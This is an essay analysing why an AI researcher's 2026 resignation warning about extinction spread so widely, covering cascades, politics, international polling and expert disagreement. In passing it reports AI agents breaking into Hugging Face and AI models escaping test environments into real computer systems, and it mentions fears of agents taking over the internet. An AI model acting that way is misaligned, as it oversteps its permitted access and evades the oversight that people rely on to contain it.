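Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. On the evening of 8 September he posted seven messages. In the first he accused both companies of racing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself, and of "gambling with our lives". In another he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He denied that this was a marketing stunt, and said that executives who sounded calm in the press had told him privately that they were afraid.

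According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. Researchers could see the danger but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, answered within an hour and a half. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

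The news site Zeteo collected more such replies on 10 September. Anna Wang of Anthropic called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Her colleague Drake Thomas wrote that he would give up all his shares in the company for a 1% better chance of survival. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was less sure about literal extinction but found the pace of development terrifying.

Others questioned Coxon's authority. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces a reply in which the political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Coxon had joined Anthropic only months earlier, and most of his work was on making models more capable rather than safer. But he had also worked for years at OpenAI, and he left Anthropic two months before he was due to receive his shares, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026).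 That timing makes a financial motive unlikely.

Amodei told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview broadcast the same day, he said the industry had lied about AI's risks for too long.

A day earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had given two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, whose targets included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

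Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with governments' help where the law makes cooperation difficult.
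3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Amodei and Coxon agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. Coxon had suggested that "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities" might be necessary, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In *I Agree With Jacob*, an account of the episode, the software blogger paddo (2026) argues that the real dispute was over who should control the technology. Coxon did not think a private company should decide whether to begin the last stage of the race. Amodei invited outsiders to watch, but in the first of his steps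 Anthropic would still decide how fast it moved.

### How large the audience was

Lichtenberg counts more than 100 million views for Coxon's first message, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's resignation message and about 1 million for Sharma's. Other reports support the figure for Coxon. *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press article in Fortune, says the posts passed 100 million views overnight, and Forlini (2026) counted over 150 million on 10 September. The first message had 169 million views by 13 September, according to paddo, whose figures for the two earlier resignations almost match Lichtenberg's.

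Reposts measure interest better than views do, because a user has to choose to repost a message, whereas one user can view it several times and scroll past without reading it. Coxon's message had 164,000 reposts after five days, and Sharma's had about 5,000 after two. That gap is about 33-fold, much smaller than the 169-fold gap in views but still very large.

Leike's message was less similar to Coxon's than Lichtenberg suggests by calling them "nearly identical." If they were nearly identical, only the circumstances could explain the difference in how they spread. But Coxon named two companies, a cause, a result and a rough date. Leike's complaint about safety and "shiny products" could have applied to a car company, and Sharma was less clear about who was putting the world in peril. Blunter wording can make a large difference by itself. For example, the YouTube video about a chatbot took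 off after its maker put "murder" in the title.

### How an availability cascade works

In 1999, the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how publicity about a danger can lead more people to believe in it, which creates more publicity. They called this an availability cascade, after the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A striking event gets people talking about a danger. Those who hear about it find the danger easier to imagine, so it seems more probable, and they mention it to others. Some people who know nothing about the danger themselves assume that so many others must have a reason for believing in it. Some who doubt it keep quiet to avoid seeming careless. Journalists and politicians respond to the interest, which gives everyone more examples to remember.

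An information cascade, in which people copy one another, can begin with very few people. Suppose 1,000 people decide, one after another, whether to repeat a warning. Each has a private hunch about whether the warning is true, and these hunches are right 70% of the time. Each can also see what everyone before them did.

1. The first person has a hunch that the warning is true and repeats it.
2. The second has the same hunch and repeats it too.
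3. The third has a hunch that it is false. But two people seem to have judged it true, and one hunch cannot outweigh two, so she repeats it.
4. The fourth can tell that the third would have repeated the warning whatever her hunch was. He therefore has the same two hunches to weigh against his own, and so does everyone after him. All 1,000 repeat the warning.

The crowd looks like 1,000 independent judgements but reflects the evidence of only two people. If the warning is true, the first two people will both believe it 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). If it is false, they will both believe it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). True warnings are therefore more likely to spread when people's hunches are good. Most people have much less evidence about superintelligence. If their hunches are no better than a coin toss, but each person thinks the others know more, true and false warnings start cascades equally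 often, 25% of the time.

A true claim can therefore cascade as easily as a false one, so a cascade is no reason to think a warning is wrong. 169 million views are also no reason to think Coxon was more likely to be right than Sharma.

The wording of a warning can change as it spreads. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Davila Montenegro (2026) worries that people will repeat Coxon's "could" as a date. By 11 September, the celebrity news site TMZ had published an article headlined *Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026). Hubinger had written "I personally think" before his 10% figure. According to a TPT transcript, a newspaper reporter interviewed on public television gave the figure as something "we think".

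The replies from AI companies' staff fit what the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called a preference cascade, in which people already believe something but say so only after others have made it safe to speak. In an availability cascade, by contrast, people come to believe something because others appear to. Wang and Thomas described fears that they and their colleagues already had. A preference cascade could also contribute to an availability cascade, if employees who stopped hiding a belief gave the public a reason to adopt it.

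### Data centres and jobs

Lichtenberg argues that Coxon drew a larger audience because opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, had prepared the public. When Hinton left Google in 2023, data centres were not a political issue. Early in 2026, Americans were still split about evenly between supporting them, opposing them and having no firm view. In February and March, three polling and research organisations found that a majority now opposed them.

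By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. In other polls, at least 71% opposed a data centre in their own area, making data centres less popular than nuclear power plants. In the first three months of the year, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had welcomed the industry, but over the summer both moved to pause or restrict construction.

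A person who opposes a data centre because of her electricity bill may become readier to believe the worst of the companies that want to build it, even if she has no particular reason to expect human extinction. She may also be more likely to share a message from an employee who says the companies are reckless. A politician who has already criticised them over electricity risks less by criticising them over extinction. According to Lichtenberg, extinction by AI had moved inside the Overton window, the range of opinions that a politician can safely express at a given time.

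The dates support this explanation only in part. Sharma resigned while opinion on data centres was still turning, which would explain his small audience. But AI company employees published their letter in July, months after a majority had turned against data centres, and Lichtenberg himself writes that no earlier warning had produced such a quick response from both parties. The letter's milder wording, which did not mention extinction, may explain the difference. The explanation also fits poorly with 2023, when the British prime minister and the White House both responded seriously to a statement about extinction even though hardly anyone was protesting against data centres.

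Worry about jobs probably helped in the same way. It had grown considerably since 2025, and it affects far more people than a planned data centre does. But it grew gradually, so it can better explain why people were receptive in September than why they reacted so strongly to one resignation.

### Lambert's account of a wildfire

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert gives more weight to what AI had done that summer. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which smouldered among specialists and went out. In his view, the Hugging Face break-in and advances in mathematics had made people more receptive to such warnings. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, on the day Coxon resigned. Anthropic had also disclosed, about a week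 apart from OpenAI, that its own models had broken out of test environments into real computer systems.

These events made the warning easier to believe. Someone who had read that AI agents escaped from a test could picture a loss of control without knowing any theory. The mathematical result may have mattered less to the public, since few people understand the problem, but it gave journalists and technologists a new example of AI succeeding where experts had failed.

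The publicity was also well timed. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Coxon had given an exclusive interview to the Wall Street Journal, which published its story 18 minutes before he posted, according to paddo. Three accounts that discuss AI policy shared his post within 15 minutes.

Lambert suspects that Coxon had also told safety campaigners about his plans and asked them to spread the word. He calls this normal practice and doesn't think it was a mass political campaign, because nobody involved seems to have expected such a reaction. Advance contact with a newspaper can explain a strong start, but it doesn't explain the size of the final audience well, since campaigners often arrange exclusive interviews and few reach 100 million views.

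paddo offers another reason, which is that serving employees confirmed what Coxon had written. Without them he was one young man with a grievance, but Hubinger's reply made it much harder to dismiss him. Zeteo recorded 40.2 million views for that reply, more than six times as many as Leike's resignation received. The difficulty is that people may have noticed the reply only because Coxon's thread was already popular. Twitter's software could also have promoted the thread early for some trivial reason, after which the cascade did the rest. With only one event of this size to study, nobody can separate these causes.

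Lambert thinks Coxon was sincere but disagrees with him about extinction. He considers estimates of its probability useless, and puts his own so low that it is not worth discussing. He worries more about AI-assisted attacks on vital infrastructure or with biological agents. He has two main reasons for doubting the higher figures:

- **The people making them.** He thinks many staff at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, are out of touch and work with "a religious energy". They were right to expect rapid progress when others did not, but this does not mean they are right about what comes next.
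- **The speed of self-improvement.** AI is excellent at some tasks, such as mathematics and programming, but much weaker at others that need intuition or creativity. People also still have to decide what to build and how to share out computing power. He therefore expects AI to speed up research without causing a runaway explosion.

The point about staff is a good reason not to treat Hubinger's 10% as a measurement. But if nobody can estimate the probability of extinction, Lambert has no better basis for calling it negligible than Hubinger has for putting it above 10%. Lambert's argument about self-improvement is stronger, because he identifies tasks that could hold AI back. But that argument is about speed, and a superintelligence that arrived slowly could still be dangerous.

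### Sanders, Bannon and the others

On 15 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, who agree on little else, spoke at the same event in Washington, the Pro-Human Assembly. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that several hundred people attended. The Future of Life Institute organised the event, so the safety community was again prepared when public interest grew. The politicians who spoke about AI that month wanted very different things.

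| Politician | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders, independent senator, and Greg Casar, Democratic representative | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until new safety rules exist; Sanders also wants a treaty with China |
| Elizabeth Warren, Democratic senator | Pause advanced AI |
| Steve Bannon, former Trump strategist | Restrict AI by presidential order and cut China off from American chips |
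| Ted Cruz, Republican senator | Called the risk "scary as hell", which commits him to no particular policy |
| Donald Trump, Republican president | Resists calls for more government oversight |

Sanders and Bannon disagree most about China. Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a pause with President Xi Jinping. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before dealing with rules at home. Doing both would be hard, because China has little reason to accept limits on its AI from a country trying to cripple it.

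Bannon and Sanders both distrust rich technology companies. Bannon said Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs", and Sanders told the companies to stop funding super PACs that attack candidates who want strict rules. Sanders also talked about AI eliminating tens of millions of jobs. A listener could support either man without believing that AI might kill everyone, so the coalition is broader but is weaker evidence of concern about extinction.

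Sanders was already interested in the subject and drafting his bill when Coxon resigned. The resignation gave him evidence for his case, and he wrote the next day that "the very people building this technology" admitted it could threaten humanity's future. Lambert suspects that other politicians were joining a popular cause, as we would expect if the political climate decides which warnings spread.

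Political leadership could also explain why concern grew among liberals but not conservatives, which the other explanations could not. Many voters take their opinions on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust. Liberals could hear Sanders and Warren call for a pause, while conservatives heard President Trump reject regulation. Bannon and Cruz complicate this explanation, but neither has as much influence over Republican voters as Trump. Nobody seems to have tested the idea by giving voters the same warning from different politicians. Liberals could also have become more worried first, and their politicians could have followed them.

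British politicians responded within days to a resignation in San Francisco. A former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a 10% chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. The American dispute over data centres does not explain the politicians' response, since it was not taking place in their constituencies, but they may have been following the American news.

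### From the September bill to December

Sanders and Casar presented their bill on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes its main provisions:

- It would permanently ban any AI system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that is capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
- It would pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.
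- Companies would then need federal approval before putting advanced systems into use.
- Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

The first definition of superintelligence is hard to apply because AI already exceeds people at some mental tasks but not others, and regulators would have to decide which abilities count. The second definition is closer to what Bostrom feared, but regulators could not safely test whether a system was able to destroy humanity.

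Current employees of AI companies supported the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course. Supporting a ban went well beyond the July letter, whose signatories had asked only for the means to slow down.

The bill had little chance of passing in a Congress where Republicans held the majority and members had struggled to agree on much milder rules. If it does not pass by early January 2027, it lapses and must be reintroduced. Sanders had also briefed senators on AI's dangers the week before the assembly.

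The November midterm elections were not a clear vote on extinction risk either. Candidates backed by the industry's super PACs did badly in competitive races, but those groups' advertisements often did not mention AI. Voters could also have been punishing AI companies over jobs or electricity prices. Very few voters named AI as a top issue in the last poll to ask, in early summer, and nobody has published a comparable figure from after Coxon's resignation.

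AI companies kept discussing extinction after the publicity faded. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in late October, it listed the end of humanity among the risks for investors, according to a headline on Fortune's *Dario Amodei* news page. Companies list even remote dangers in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the entry doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks extinction is. But the company would have found it hard to leave the subject out after its head of alignment research had publicly put the chance above 10%.

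## What other countries and experiments show

In the United States, the safety community, the AI companies, the popular books and the technology all gained influence within a few years of one another, so their effects are hard to separate in American polls. Many other countries got ChatGPT without a local safety movement or a leading laboratory, which makes them a useful comparison. Experiments can also help, because a researcher can give people one new argument and see how their views change.

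### The same question in nine Western countries

The explanations lead to different predictions about where people should be worried:

- If the safety community, its books or the AI companies created the concern, it should be strongest in the United States and Britain and weak in countries that have little of any of them.
- If people are responding to the technology, concern should be similar wherever they use capable AI.
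- If the fear draws on Christian ideas about the end of the world, it should be stronger in countries with a Christian heritage than in India, China or Japan.
- If the political climate decides, concern should depend on what each country's leaders say about AI.

In August 2025, YouGov asked people in nine Western countries which causes of human extinction were most likely. They could choose up to three from a list, according to the American version of the questions in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Depending on the country, 9% to 16% chose robots or AI and 53% to 65% chose nuclear war, as YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports.

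A local community or industry therefore seems to make little difference. Britain has Google DeepMind and had Bostrom's institute until 2024, while Denmark has nothing comparable, yet the British figure was at most seven points above the Danish one. General opinions of AI varied much more. Only 25% to 28% of people in the four English-speaking countries expected its benefits to outweigh its drawbacks, compared with 49% in Spain. But Danes and Spaniards also watch American films and read news first reported in English, so the poll does not rule out the influence of a community whose ideas spread around the world.

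The YouGov poll is also a reason for caution about the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys. In April 2024, 15% of the Observatory's American participants named AI without seeing a list. More than a year later, at most 16% of YouGov's American sample picked AI from a list, even though people usually find it easier to pick an answer than to think of one. This supports the suspicion that the Observatory's paid participants know the idea better than other Americans do.

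Australia has no leading AI company, but about 8 in 10 Australians agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In July 2023, 70% of American voters had agreed with almost the same statement. People's tendency to agree with statements that sound responsible probably raised both figures, but it does not explain why the Australian figure was at least as high.

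### India, Indonesia and Japan

The Elders, a group of former world leaders, commissioned a poll of 10,659 people in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia in August 2024. According to The Elders' *Existential threats*, 60% of respondents considered AI a significant threat. Only 2,058 respondents were American, so even if all of them agreed, about half of those in the other four countries must have agreed too.

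GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) covers more countries but only Generation Z, people born since the late 1990s. The table compares the share who called the dangers of AI "very serious" with three factors that might explain it.

| Country | "Very serious" | Large AI safety community | Leading AI companies | Christian heritage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
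| India | 40% | No | No | No |
| Indonesia | 39% | No | No | No |
| Britain | 30% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | 24% | No | No | Yes |
| China | 13% | No | Yes | No |
| Italy | 13% | No | No | Yes |
| Japan | 12% | No | No | No |

None of the three matches the pattern. Young Indians were as worried as young Americans, and young Italians were hardly more worried than young Japanese. Indonesia is mostly Muslim, and Islam has its own tradition about the end of the world, but that doesn't explain the results for India or Italy.

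Hearing more about AI doesn't explain the pattern either. In a 2025 survey of 25 countries, Pew Research Center found that about half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India. However, both the Elders and GlobeScan asked about threats or dangers in general, so a young Indian worried about her software career could have called the dangers very serious without having heard of superintelligence.

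By 2026, a Public First poll in 15 countries, including Japan, Nigeria and Vietnam, had found that people were more worried about AI than about immigration, energy security or geopolitical rivalries, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. Respondents feared both losing jobs and losing control of AI. The technology's worldwide reach explains such widespread concern better than a campaign based in California does.

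An earlier trend is weak evidence against the technology explanation, though. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025 by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France, 9 in China and 5 in Britain. If better AI simply made people more afraid, those shares should have fallen after ChatGPT came out. The evidence is weak because people can become more hopeful about medicine and more afraid of extinction at the same time.

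### Chinese opinion

China is the hardest case for the view that people worry about AI because it has become so capable. Chinese companies make some of the world's best models, so the public there should be worried if that view is right. The political explanation implies an unworried public, because China's leaders promote AI as the basis of future growth.

Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two most prestigious universities, in April 2024. Only 17% agreed that AI could threaten the human race, and 64% disagreed. The students ranked AI last among possible causes of extinction. In the American poll on which the question was modeled, 44% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would wipe out humanity.

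Part of that gap may come from comparing elite students with a whole population. In 2024, only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed that extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters. The Chinese students were also less likely to expect machines to surpass people, which may have given them less reason to fear superintelligence. Half thought AI would one day be more intelligent than humans, while 67% of Americans in another poll thought it at least moderately likely.

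The students took the danger more seriously when the question was only about AI. When asked which of AI's risks concerned them most, they made existential risk their first choice more often than any other risk except surveillance. A student could consistently think that nuclear war is much more likely than AI to end humanity and that extinction is still among the worst things AI could do.

Language and politics make these answers harder to compare. The Chinese survey used "frontier AI" because "transformative AI" had no good literal translation. Students gave their WeChat account names to get paid, so some may have worried that the authorities could identify them. That matters most for questions where the government's position is known, such as regulation, which 85% supported.

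Other Chinese survey results on pausing AI vary so widely that no single one is very reliable. In Corvino and Li's survey, 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems. A Beijing research centre found 27% support for pausing work on systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Elders' review of existing polls reports 79% support for a pause in AI development.

A small study points the other way. For *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), 52 people in Germany and 60 in China rated how likely various developments were within ten years, on a scale from −100% to +100%. The Germans gave "AI will destroy humanity" −54%. The Chinese participants' lowest rating for any statement was −42%, for AI making political decisions, so they rated AI destroying humanity as more likely than the Germans did. But each person rated only 15 of the 71 statements, so only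 about a dozen people in each country rated this one. Most participants were friends or relatives of the researchers, or people those contacts had recruited.

Optimism in Chinese polls may also hide some anxiety. More than 85% of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, but Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* argues that optimism and fear can look alike among people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s. Workers who expect AI to replace anyone who can't use it may study it eagerly out of fear.

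### Trust in government

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Trust in government made no clear difference to whether people thought AI needed regulation. Trust matters when comparing countries because people who trust their government to control AI might worry less about it, which could make China look calmer than the United States for reasons unrelated to the danger.

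They also showed people pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Overall, people chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and modest in India. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance, although support for regulating AI was higher there than in most of the other countries.

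In Lundgren and Tallberg's study, left-wing and right-wing respondents had similar preferences about how to regulate AI. Being on the left therefore doesn't seem to make people want stricter rules everywhere, which gives some support to the political explanation that American voters are divided because they follow their own leaders. But the questions were about regulation in workplaces, policing and war, and someone can want strict rules for police software without fearing extinction.

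### An hour of argument at Harvard

If books, videos and campaigners raised concern, hearing their argument should make people more worried, especially those who have not heard it before. A talk presenting that argument should have little effect if concern grew only because of the technology itself.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a public lecture at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put objections to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, audience members chose a range for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

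The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among the 89 people who answered both times. The change depended on how much people already knew about the argument.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
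| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The books and community explanations predict this pattern, but we would also expect it if newcomers found a skilled speaker persuasive and had not yet thought of good replies. The fall among self-described experts comes from only two people.

The study probably overstates how much such a talk would affect the public. Its participants had chosen to attend a lecture with an alarming title, and their average estimate was already about 50%. The study had no comparison group, and some participants may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, who also co-wrote the study and campaigns on the subject.

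Hoes and Gilardi's randomised experiments avoid these problems, and in them headlines about existential risk also made people slightly more worried. Neither study measured whether the effect lasted. If it fades within a week, a single video or talk would explain very little of a rise over several years, though the effect could still build up if people keep encountering the idea.

### Does knowing more reduce worry?

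Some sceptics think people fear extinction by AI because they don't understand how it works. If they are right, people who understand AI better should be less worried.

Experts in Germany seem calmer about AI than the public. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared how 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts judged the same 71 statements about AI's future, from new jobs to machines that treat humans as a threat. Overall, the experts thought the developments were more likely but less risky than the public did.

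American polling suggests the opposite. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that in late 2024, 36% of adults were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. People are poor judges of their own knowledge, though, and watching many alarming videos about AI may make someone feel well informed.

The two results could both be right if knowing how AI works and knowing the arguments about its dangers have different effects. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with professional or graduate-level experience in AI. Bostrom's book depends on two claims, one of which is instrumental convergence, and 63% of those surveyed had never heard of it or knew only the name. The people least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned.

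Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their basic ideas better. But the same pattern would appear in a closed group whose new members learn its vocabulary and adopt its fears at the same time. Worried people also have more reason to read about safety. About one in ten of those invited replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, so the survey can't show whether the knowledge or the worry came first.

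Still, concern extended beyond safety specialists. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought people generally overstated those risks.

### Where experts' arguments part

Long discussion is a better test of both ideas. If the worried side had never heard good objections, or the sceptics had never heard the full argument, talking at length should bring them closer together. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) describes an earlier "adversarial collaboration" in which small groups of opposing experts worked together for months to find the source of their disagreement, but their views converged little.

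This suggests that ignorance and isolation aren't the main reasons experts disagree, but it doesn't show that either side was right. People who have defended a position in public for years may keep it even after hearing a good objection.

Koçak and colleagues looked for the source of the disagreement without bringing anyone together:

1. They collected what guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast had said about AI's risks between 2018 and 2026.
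2. They used language models to break each argument into a conclusion and its premises, including premises the speaker had left unstated. The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causes, values and definitions.
3. They paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other speakers, and found 7,526 pairs that contradicted each other.
4. In each pair they looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled the others.

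If ignorance divided the two sides, they should disagree mainly about current facts. If the TESCREAL thesis explained the divide, they should disagree about values, such as whether it would be good for posthumans to settle space.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
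| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements were about causes and forecasts. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and argues that humanity would get no second chance after a failure.

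This fits the view that experts react to the technology and disagree about where it is going. It also helps explain why months of discussion changed so little, since nobody can yet check how a superintelligence would behave.

The method has weaknesses. One podcast's guests are not typical of AI researchers, let alone voters. Language models sorted the arguments, although two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 they checked. Koçak and colleagues also studied only the reasons people gave in public. An engineer who took up the subject because he hoped to live forever could still argue entirely from forecasts, so the result is better evidence against a clash of values in the debate than against a religious motive behind it.
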